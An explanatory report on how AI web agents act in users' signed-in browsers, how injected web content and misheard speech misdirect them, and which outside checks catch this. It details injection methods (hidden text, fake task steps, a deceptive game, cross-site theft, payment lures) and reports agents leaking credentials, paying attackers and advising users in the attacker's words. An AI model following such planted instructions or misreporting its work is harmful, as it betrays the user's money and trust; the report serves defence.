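# Checking what AI web agents do before it cannot be undone

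## How a web agent turns a command into an action

A web agent is a program in which an AI model reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. The user types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out in a browser, often one where the user is already signed in to email, shops or a bank. Some agents are complete browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, and open-source frameworks such as Browser Use let developers build their own agents.

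A click by the agent has the same effect as a click by the user, so an error can move money or send a message. A validation layer is a set of checks that run between the user's command and the agent's action and can block the action, flag it as questionable or request approval.

Such a layer has to deal with cases like this invented one. A user who has signed in to a payment site tells an agent, "send fifteen dollars to Sam for lunch." The site lists two contacts with that name, Sam Ortiz and Sam Patel. Under an earlier payment, a stranger has left a comment telling AI agents to send lunch money to a different account. The agent can pay the wrong Sam, pay fifty dollars because it misrecognized "fifteen", or pay the stranger.

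### From speech to a command

A typed command reaches the model as text, while speech takes one of two routes. In the older route, which engineers call a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text model works from the transcript. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes newer systems that feed the audio directly to a model. The direct route cuts delay and keeps tone and emphasis, which a plain transcript drops.

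The transcript is useful to a validation layer because a program can check it and a person can read it before the agent acts. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the cascade for developers who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before the agent responds. It also describes a mixed design, GPT-Live, in which one model handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, while the developer's application controls permissions.

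The two routes may differ less than their designs suggest. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, paired three audio models with cascades built on the same underlying language model and compared their answers one by one. The audio model Ultravox and its matching cascade reached an agreement score of 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less closely with its cascade. The tasks were questions and classifications, and the models are now old, so the result applies only loosely to payment commands. Still, everything that matters in "send fifteen dollars to Sam" is in the words, so a developer loses little by keeping a transcript for commands of that kind.

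The system must decide when it has heard enough. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the commitment boundary. Until then, a guess about the user's words or intent can still change before it becomes stored state, a plan or a request ready to execute. The paper distinguishes this boundary from the moment when the speaker appears to have stopped talking. For example, a user may pause after "send fifteen dollars to Sam" and then add "Patel".

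### The loop

The user states the task once, and the web agent then works in a loop. Hossen (2026) describes the usual form of this loop in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. The software around the model converts the current page into input for the model, the model outputs one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software executes them in the browser. The next turn starts from the changed page.

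Paying Sam might take six turns: open the site, click "Send", search for Sam, select a contact, type the amount, click "Pay". Only the last is a committing action, one that changes something outside the agent's working page. Other examples are sending, posting, deleting and granting access. The form of an action doesn't show whether it is committing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click carries little meaning in itself but can still confirm a destructive operation.

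Chen and colleagues write the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the agent's internal state carried over from earlier steps, oₜ is what it currently observes, g is the user's goal and c is the set of constraints on the task. The stranger's comment enters through oₜ and can persist in hₜ from the next step onward. All four inputs affect the choice of action, and the formula does not give g priority over oₜ.

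The model usually runs on a different computer from the browser. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of a court case, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. The user's own browser makes every request to the website.

### What the model receives as "the page"

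A browser turns a page's HTML code into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Developers can pass this tree directly to the model, but it is bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a single text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML.

The browser also maintains an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page for screen readers and other assistive software. The tree lists each element's role, label and state. Vardanyan's text box takes up only a few lines in it, and the agent can type into the box by giving its reference number. But the tree depends on the site's own labelling, and many sites leave buttons unlabelled. It may also fail to show that a dialog box covers a button.

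The third form is a screenshot. The model names a point on the screen to click, or the software draws numbered labels over the clickable elements and the model picks a number. Screenshots work on any application, which is why the benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots for its main results. Small, dense targets such as the days in a calendar are hard to click because the point has to land inside a cell 24 pixels wide.

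How much the form matters depends on the model. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a filter or picking a date. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of them when it received a screenshot with the accessibility tree, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to click by coordinates. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only the screenshot and coordinates (83.8%) than with the accessibility tree as well (81.5%). Small failure rates also compound over a task. Guan and colleagues calculate that if a task needs five interactions, each 80% reliable and independent of the others, all five succeed only about 33% of the time.

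Whether an action refers to the accessibility tree or to coordinates affects the validation layer as well as the agent. An action that uses the tree includes a description of its target, such as a button labelled "Pay Sam Ortiz". An action that uses coordinates gives only a pair of numbers, so the layer must look up the element at that point before it can check the click. In both cases the label comes from the page, and whoever controls the page can make it misleading.

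### Why the website cannot tell who is clicking

When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats the cookie as proof of who is asking. Cookies and related browser state make up the session, which an agent inherits when it works in the user's browser. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that this happens automatically for agents that run as extensions. The payment site receives "pay $15 to Sam Patel" with the same valid cookie whether a person or an agent pressed the button.

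Other technical signals help little. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that many agents run in ordinary Chromium-based browsers, which identify themselves to sites generically, and that some run on the user's own machine and so share its home network address. The researchers built a test website and sent seven agents and 56 students through it. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web security company, caught one of the seven agents. A classifier the researchers trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement caught all seven, so a site that analyses behaviour can sometimes recognise an agent. This would show only that software was clicking on the payment site, not whether the user wanted this payment.

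*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an internet standards draft, would let agents and other automated programs identify themselves by signing their requests cryptographically, but only if their operators choose to take part. Perplexity declined to send Amazon a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Perplexity's assistant, and Amazon sued. On August 4, 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred the assistant from Amazon's site, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. Amazon has asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports.

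### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers already keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do copies of it on port 80 and port 8080. If a user has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another, the policy stops the malicious site's code from reading the bank's page or its cookies.

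The same-origin policy restrains scripts, but an agent is not a script and can carry data between sites. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, show that whatever an agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history, and that it can later type that data into a form on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They demonstrated this kind of data theft on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for it in three others. They conclude that in those browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. A prompt injection is text or other content, placed where the model will read it, that the model treats as an instruction although the user never gave it.

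Applying the old rule to the agent's own actions would solve only part of the problem, because it would block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones. *SPIDES* (2026) gives an example of each. An agent that looks up a product on one site and orders it on another has to carry the product's name across, which is harmless. But a hostile private message on a social network can lead an agent to copy the user's recovery email address into a public profile on the same network, without crossing any boundary between origins. Sam's case is the second kind, since the stranger's comment and the "Pay" button are on the same site.

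### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it holds one party's authority and another party leads it to misuse that authority. Hossen takes the idea from Hardy, whose example was a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it let users choose the name of the output file. A user who entered the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite that file. The permission came from one party and the file name from another, and the compiler never checked whether the permission applied to the user's request.

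A web agent acts with the authority of the user's logged-in session, but text on a page can determine whom it pays. In a related attack, one site makes the user's browser send a request to another site. Websites have long defended against this by accepting only requests that come from their own forms. That defence fails here because the agent opens the real form and fills it in, just as the user would.

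The deputy lacks a rule about whose instructions to follow. A web agent's rule is to trust the user's command and treat everything on the page as untrusted. This applies to reputable sites too, because a single page can mix the site's own text with comments, reviews and advertisements from strangers. The agent still needs the page, since it can't find out anywhere else that there are two Sams. It may use facts from the page, such as a contact's account name, but the page cannot authorize it to act.

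Once the model has read a page, its own writing is also untrusted. In 53 of Hossen's test runs, the service refused to let the agent approve an outsider's request for access to the user's account. In 49 of those runs, the agent's final report advised the user to approve the request, usually in the attacker's wording.

### The four checks, in order

A validation layer applies the rule through four questions.

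1. **Is the command clear?** "Sam" fits two contacts, so the layer has to ask. It often cannot know this when the user speaks, and the question comes up again once the agent has found the contact list.
2. **Is the site or action permitted?** An allowlist, a list of permitted sites or actions with everything else refused, can admit the payment site and refuse any other site to which a comment links.
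3. **Does this action serve the request?** A payment to the stranger's account is on a permitted site and is a permitted kind of action, but it does not match the command. Ordinary code can compare the payee and amount, or a critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes, can judge the match.
4. **Does the user approve?** In a confirmation, the agent pauses, shows the pending action ("Pay $15 to Sam Patel") and goes ahead only if the user agrees.

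The layer checks first that the command is clear, because the third check needs something definite to compare the action with. It looks the action up in a list before any model judges it, because a lookup is quick and gives the same answer every time. It asks the user last, because people who have to approve too many actions stop reading what they approve. How often it should ask depends largely on whether the user could undo the action. The layer also has to examine the action just before it runs, because the page can change between the check and the click.

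*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Google's Chrome browser. One component decides which origins are relevant to the task, and a critic vets each action after the main model proposes it. The agent is designed to pause for the user before purchases, payments and messages.

### Why the checks sit outside the model

A language model receives its instructions and page content as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, so a simple instruction to obey the user and ignore orders on web pages may fail. Google (2026), in its security guidance for agent developers, concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. Chrome therefore keeps raw page content away from both the critic, which receives only a description of the proposed action, and the component that selects origins. This leaves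 an attacker who writes on the page with no direct way to give either of them instructions.

Hossen tested the same rule in both places. The agents had a harmless task, such as summarising a page, but a two-sentence note on the page described a change to the user's account as part of that task, though the user hadn't asked for it. With no defence, the agents made the change in all 73 runs. Hossen then told one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the pages labelled the note as untrusted, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded with the same instruction, so how well the instruction worked depended on cues that a real attacker would leave out.

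Hossen moved the rule to the website's server, which then compared each request with the details in the user's task. The server had received those details before the agent opened any page. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and the server rejected every one. The action went through in all 73 runs where the task named it.

The developer of an agent rarely controls the website's server, but Hossen notes that the comparison can also run in the user's browser, provided that the outgoing request contains all the details that need checking, as a payment request with a payee and an amount might. The experiment's tasks were also easier than those a real payment agent would face. The program that extracted the permitted details recognised only the fixed wordings of the test tasks, which named each party in full. It could not have determined the payee from "send fifteen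 dollars to Sam".

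## How web pages can misdirect an agent

The stranger's comment on the payment site is an indirect prompt injection: the attacker never writes to the model, and the user's own agent brings it the text. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it. Reviews, comments, adverts, emails and shared documents all serve, and none of them requires control of the site that displays them.
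2. The user gives the agent a harmless task that leads to this text, such as summarising a page.
3. The attacker's text reaches the model along with the rest of the page.
4. The model treats the text as an instruction and outputs an action that serves the attacker.
5. The software executes the action, which may be a committing one such as a payment, in the user's signed-in session.

The attacker carries out only the first step and needs neither the user's password nor malicious software on the user's computer. In 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated the sequence on Comet. According to Vardanyan, the team hid instructions in parts of a page the user could not see. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords, the codes sites send to confirm a login, from the user's email.

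An email can carry the instructions too. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) reports on work that Zenity Labs presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. When a user asks an agent to sort the inbox, the agent may follow an instruction hidden in a message, even one the user hasn't opened, and read files, send data to the attacker or help the attacker take over accounts.

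Hidden text works because the model can receive text that the user can't see. An attacker can write white text on a white background, move text off the edge of the screen, or put it in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. Sites can also attach labels that screen readers announce but the screen doesn't show. Agents differ in how much hidden text they pass to the model. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner put a hidden element on a test page, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome read it, but the other five browsers they tested did not. An attack can also use visible text, since the user may not be watching while the agent works.

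### Instructions that replace the task

In the crudest injections, an attacker tells the model to drop the user's task and do something else, often while claiming special authority. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained an HTML comment addressed to the project's AI agent, which looks for duplicate reports. In the comment, the attacker invented a maintenance mode and told the agent to copy an access token to a place from which a later step might publish it.

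Copying a token is unrelated to finding duplicate reports, so a check that compares the action with the task has a good chance of catching it. The other kinds of misdirection are harder to catch because the harmful action looks like part of the task.

### Notes that pose as a step of the task

An attacker can leave the user's task in place and add a step to it. Hossen's note about an account change worked this way. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks on a larger scale in *When Bots Take the Bait*. They call the attacks social engineering, the term for tricking people into unsafe acts by persuasion.

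The researchers tested five open-source agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The 500 tasks covered shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. On each test page, an attacker tried to persuade the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or disclose personal details or sensitive data such as a card number. The attacker used one of five forms of persuasion: a trusted sender, urgency, a claim that most users had already agreed, a reward, or an extra step in the workflow. The researchers then checked each agent's log for the harmful action.

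The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurred, averaged 67.5% and ranged from 62.6% for Skyvern-AI to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. Extra workflow steps (76.0%) and forged trusted senders (75.8%) worked best, while urgency (62.6%) worked least well.

A smaller experiment suggests that extra steps work because they seem to be part of the task. Wu and colleagues asked the agents to register a user for a course and varied the wording at the end of the form. With no added wording, the attack succeeded in 55.0% of runs. The rate was 78.4% when the text presented the harmful step as part of registering for the same course, and 48.4% when it named a different course. The agents often justified the step by repeating the injected wording about completing the registration.

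Claims of authority also helped the attacker. Removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages with forged senders reduced the attacks' average success rate by 14.3%. One agent had justified its action by citing the need to comply with government regulations. After the researchers removed the word "government", the agent wrote in its log that it should not disclose personal information.

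Attacks succeeded in about 54% of trials when the action contradicted the user's goal, but in 81.0% when the action was what the user wanted and only the setting was false, such as a sharing task that leads to a misspelled copy of the real site. This is the most awkward result for a validation layer, because a check that compares only the action with the request would pass these cases. The layer also has to verify the site or the recipient.

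These percentages probably overstate the risk from current models, since GPT-4o is old and the researchers built most of the pages themselves. Four of the strongest combinations had a 12.4% lower success rate on 104 test pages cloned from 26 real websites. Much of that drop came from agents getting lost on complicated pages, and the rate stayed above 70% when the researchers counted only successes and refusals. Even on the simple pages, refusals accounted for only 72.4% of the failed attacks. The rest were timeouts, clicks that had no effect and similar mistakes. A more capable model may refuse more often, but it will also make fewer of the mistakes that caused attacks to fail.

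### Forms that send more than they show

A form can include fields for information the task does not require. In the survey tasks, Wu and colleagues added such fields near the end. In the course experiment, requests without any persuasive wording succeeded 55.0% of the time, which suggests that a plain request is often enough. An agent trying to complete a form tends to fill in every field.

The agents were more careful when a form asked for sensitive data than when it asked for permissions. They disclosed sensitive data, such as card and identity numbers, in 56.4% of trials, but granted unneeded permissions, such as access to the camera or location, in 80.9%.

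Forms can also send data that isn't visible on the screen. HTML allows hidden fields, which the browser submits together with the visible ones, so a payment form could show one payee's name and send another's account number. A form can also submit itself without a click. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a page whose form submitted its contents automatically once the agent had typed into the text box. A layer that checks only clicks on "Send" or "Pay" would miss this, because typing on such a page is itself a committing action.

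Passwords are exposed in a similar way. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed a password into a field that displayed it as dots, Claude for Chrome and Atlas's Agent Mode could both report the password. An agent that can read a masked password can also type it into another field.

### False contexts

A model can also treat a real action as make-believe. The browser-security company LayerX tested this with a web-page puzzle based on the video game *BioShock*. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers; for example, the answer to two plus two had to be five. The researchers asked six tools to play it: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude for Chrome.

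Once an agent had worked out that wrong answers won, the game sent it to another page to copy the contents of a text box. The link belonged to the game but redirected to a code repository that the user's employer kept on GitHub, where the user was signed in. The agent copied login credentials from a file there and submitted them to the game as its final answer. All six tools did this, and none recognised the step as a breach of its safety rules. LayerX had planted the file, which was harmless.

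LayerX does not report how many times it ran the test on each tool, so the result shows that the attack can work on all six, but not how often. The company notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists the problem as fixed in Atlas and says that Anthropic's patch failed and that Perplexity closed the report. It received no response from the other three vendors.

The false game weakens only the model's judgement. A check outside the model that limited the task to the game's own site could have stopped the agent at GitHub, but only if it checked the address where the redirect ended, not just the address in the link.

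### What a page can reach on other sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested how far a single page can reach in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They built pages on two separate origins, some with frames, which are pages embedded inside other pages, as adverts often are. Each page listed different animals that a fictional person called Alice liked. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked, and could tell from its answer which pages it had read.

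The researchers then asked the agents to type into a form. In another test, a page contained instructions to fill in two fields, and the user asked the agent to take any actions the page specified. If an agent did not do something, the researchers tried at least three times in new chats and counted a single success as a "yes". A "no" in the table therefore means only that these attempts failed.

| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types when the user asks | Follows the test page's instructions |
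|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
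| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An agent that can read another site's content and type can be tricked into leaking that content. The researchers demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary of a page, Atlas included text from a frame on another origin and entered the summary into the page's self-submitting form, which sent it to the attacker's server. An embedded frame could also steal from the page around it. This second attack is more practical because many sensitive sites refuse to load inside a frame, while many ordinary pages carry third-party adverts.

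Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities, but the researchers had no working injection for them and did not try to develop a sophisticated one. The injection on Atlas was simplified, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete attack. The study therefore shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but not how hard the injection is.

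The same abilities would let one site forge actions on another, for example by having the agent fill in and submit a form there. Claude for Chrome can do more than the others because it is an extension that can run its own code inside any page. In a demonstration, it followed instructions in a frame from a different site and altered the page, but only after the user confirmed.

A web page can cause harm without an injected instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine facts from past chats about different websites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank page that lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, but it may still supply the false number from memory when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later.

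*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, offers a way to map these flows. It divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. In the Atlas theft, data passed from one website into the chat context and from there to another website. A validation layer can check the data at each crossing between zones.

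Wang and colleagues later built a benchmark for such flows between sites, SOPBench, and it confirmed that agentic browsers allow them.

Browsers that can do less are safer. According to the University of Washington, the most limited browser in the study, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least risky. It receives only the text the user sends by clicking a "Summarize page" button. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a later guide for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

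### What researchers have found on live websites

Researchers wrote all the attacks in these experiments except the one on GitHub. To find attacks that other people have put on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

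Few of these would cause problems for a payment agent. The most common pattern is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Others are meant to improve a company's reputation, protect content from AI systems or reveal whether a visitor is a bot. Site operators placed 80.6% of them, and users added only 1.8%, for example in comments.

We can infer little about Sam's case from that last figure, though. As Google notes about its own search of Common Crawl, the archive leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. Comments under a private payment are behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for known phrases, such as variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions. They report that 99% of the injections are direct attempts to override the model's task, but a search of this kind would mostly miss a note politely worded as the next step.

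Google's threat-intelligence researchers found a similar mixture of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages were designed to steal data or delete a user's files, but these attempts were crude and looked like experiments. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text instead of known phrases. They found 43 attacks among 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub, or about one in 3.3 million. The attackers had often studied their targets. More than half of the attacks addressed the agents that a project's own maintainers use, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields.

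Most hidden text written for AI is harmless. Two thirds of what Nakibly and Babo found came from projects coordinating their own agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article about web injections by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it. A layer that rejected every page containing text written for AI would block many legitimate actions along with attacks.

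*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes the clearest attempt to take money. An attacker made a fake documentation page for a software library and pushed it up the search results. Text outside the visible area and in the page's metadata presented buying a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or by a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. The hidden text posed as a step in the agent's task, but the page also targeted human programmers, who saw the same payment options.

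Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the page with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen such small sums to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A layer that asks for confirmation only above a certain amount would let the payment through.

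In a second campaign, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank contained hidden text that presented it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied it among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when Zscaler supplied it alone. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

These results show only that some models pay in a sandbox, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that those payments came from earlier scams. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes further and states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report identifies no victim.

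The searches by Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Nakibly and Babo don't document a loss through an agent either, and could hardly have done so because they examined pages, not users' accounts. The evidence from live sites shows that a small but growing number of people are trying to misdirect agents, but the amount of harm is unknown.

### Why telling the model to ignore page instructions is not enough

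The simplest defence is to instruct the model to obey only the user, and it does help. In the Washington tests, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini all declined to follow the instructions on the page, even though the user had asked them to do what the page said. One reply cited a security rule against following instructions in web content. Hossen's similar instruction stopped some attacks, but not most.

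An agent cannot ignore everything on a page that reads like an instruction. A checkout page has instructions to enter a postcode, choose a delivery date and accept the terms, and an agent that ignored them could not buy anything. The model has to decide which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can exploit this by writing one that looks like a plausible next step. Other attacks, such as a false game or a false fact retrieved from memory, may contain no instruction that the model could recognise as hostile.

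A general warning in the prompt leaves the model to decide when it applies. Three of the frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested already had such a warning. LiteWebAgent's prompt told the agent to stay within the scope of the task, Agent-E's warned about login requests, and SeeAct's told the agent to stop if an action would be harmful. Attacks succeeded against them 72.0%, 70.6% and 65.6% of the time, respectively, compared with 66.6% for Browser Use. The frameworks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings, but it shows no sign that they offered much protection.

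Cleaning up the input can protect against some attacks better than a warning does. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, it carried out none. Removing HTML comments takes developers little effort, but it leaves in place any text that is visible on the page, such as the comment under Sam's payment.

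Even a low failure rate matters when an attacker can reach many agents with one page. If an instruction to the model stopped 99% of attempts and 10,000 agents read the page, about 100 would still do what the attacker wanted. Vardanyan considers even minimal failure rates unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software. Attackers can also keep rewording an injection until it works, which is why Roesner and Kohlbrenner call defence inside the model an arms race.

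## How spoken commands go wrong

An agent can also do the wrong thing because it misunderstood the user at the start, even when no page misleads it. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) identify three decisions that bad audio can disrupt: what the agent understands, whom it follows and when it acts.

In Sam's case, noise can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", a friend at the table can call out "fifty" as a joke, or the user can say "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the agent pays before the correction. All three errors put the same wrong amount in the form. A check that compares the payment with the recorded command may miss the error because the recorded command is wrong too.

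Most experiments on these errors use tool calls instead of web pages. In a tool call, the model sends a program a request with named values, such as a payee and an amount. A web agent types the same values into a form.

### What was said

Speech recognisers do well on clear speech but much worse on some other kinds. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on recordings of real people in four languages. It measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In English, the average rate was 4.1% for people reading aloud and 19.9% for conversation. Inserting short stretches of noise between pieces of speech raised the rate for conversation to 87.6%. Human listeners averaged 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so the speech was still intelligible.

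Short commands are especially difficult to recognise. The recognisers' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9% on English utterances of fewer than six words. A short clip contains little sound, and a model that relies heavily on learned language patterns may fill in the rest. On a separate measure of invented content, the recognisers scored 20.5% to 38.5% for short English utterances and 6.1% to 12.4% for recordings that stopped mid-sentence. Tay and colleagues warn that a recogniser might complete "delete" as "delete all", and they report a transcript in which "can" became "can't". Spoken approvals are also at risk because "yes" and "no" are very short.

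Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, show how such mistakes reach a tool call. They converted written requests into synthetic speech and gave both versions to the same models. On 313 requests that needed a tool call, three models were 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate with speech than with text. When a model succeeded with the text but failed with the audio, the most common fault was a wrong value in the right field of the right tool. This fault accounted for 39.5% to 57.2% of these failures, depending on the model. A program that checks only whether every field has a valid entry would accept most calls with this fault.

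Names and email addresses are especially easy to get wrong. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phoned voice agents with 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. The agents often failed at the identity check because they got the caller's name or email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out. A web agent can match "Sam" against a contact list, but it has no list to match a new payee's address against.

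An assistant may also fill in a value that it didn't hear at all. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) tested Siri and Google Assistant with requests that ended in unintelligible sounds. The assistants most often asked for the missing information. But when the researchers garbled the street name in a request for directions, Google Assistant gave the route to the user's home address.

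### Who said it

A voice assistant may treat everything it hears as coming from one person. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person asks whether to order the new pasta and another says no, let's get the usual. The assistant can mistake this for a single user changing their mind. In the same way, an agent could replace the user's "fifteen" with a bystander's "fifty", even if it hears both numbers perfectly.

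Lee and colleagues tested five audio models on 2,000 synthetic clips in which a second voice interrupts the user. Under their rule, a model should use an interruption that helps with the user's goal, such as a correction, and ignore any other. The models followed this rule in only 19% to 24% of clips, but they had not been told it, so the figures overstate the problem. On a five-point helpfulness scale, ChatGPT-4o-audio scored 4.06, close to the 4.16 of a model the researchers had trained for the task.

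Instructions made only a modest difference. The researchers told one model that several people were in the room and how to treat the second speaker. It then followed the rule in 37% of clips, up from 24%, mainly because it ignored second speakers whether or not they were helpful.

Training the same model raised the figure to 83%, and to 60% on 100 recordings of real people. After the first attempt at training, the model recognised words typical of interruptions instead of a change of voice. It responded as if someone had interrupted in 86% of clips where a single voice spoke the whole exchange. Adding ordinary one-speaker conversations and single-voice versions of the interruptions to the training data cut this to 16%.

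Even the researchers' rule is too permissive for payments, because it lets a bystander's correction change the request. The friend who says "fifty" may be helping or joking, but only the user can authorise the amount.

Agents also react to sounds that aren't meant for them. Ray and colleagues had their simulated callers cough, murmur "mm-hmm" and say "hold on" to someone else. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of these sounds, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. An agent waiting for approval could take a stray "mm-hmm" for a yes.

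### Whether the speaker has finished

Some voice agents are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. They can start work while the user is still talking, which saves time but risks acting on half a sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems with 100 recordings of 12 people who hesitated, restarted and corrected themselves. Among the five systems that process speech directly, the share of tool calls made before the user had finished ranged from 10.8% for GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for Grok.

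One speaker asked to fly to Rome on June 1, then changed the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The sixth system, a cascade, also searched for Rome, but because its recogniser had finalised the first part of the sentence before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime applied both corrections and gave a satisfactory reply.

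Systems completed between 17.6% (the cascade) and 58.8% (GPT-Realtime) of the tasks in which speakers corrected themselves. These figures are rough, since only 21 of the 100 scenarios tested a correction. An agent that misses a correction can safely repeat a flight search, but with a payment, it has already sent the money.

Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, but in 86% of those cases it had made tool calls. A user who hears nothing may repeat the command, and the agent could then pay Sam twice.

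A system can also stop listening too soon. *VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) examined four voice-control systems that require fixed command formats, including those from Apple and Microsoft. If the user pauses for longer than one or two seconds, these systems discard the partial command and often treat the next words as a new one.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

The effect of noise varied across the studies. Laskar and colleagues mixed in sounds from places such as cafés and buses, and the model they tested lost only a little accuracy. Ray and colleagues found that noise lowered scores on retail tasks by an average of 4 points. Accents lowered them by 10 points, and interruptions, coughs and side remarks by 7. Tay and colleagues found that some kinds of noise ruined the transcript.

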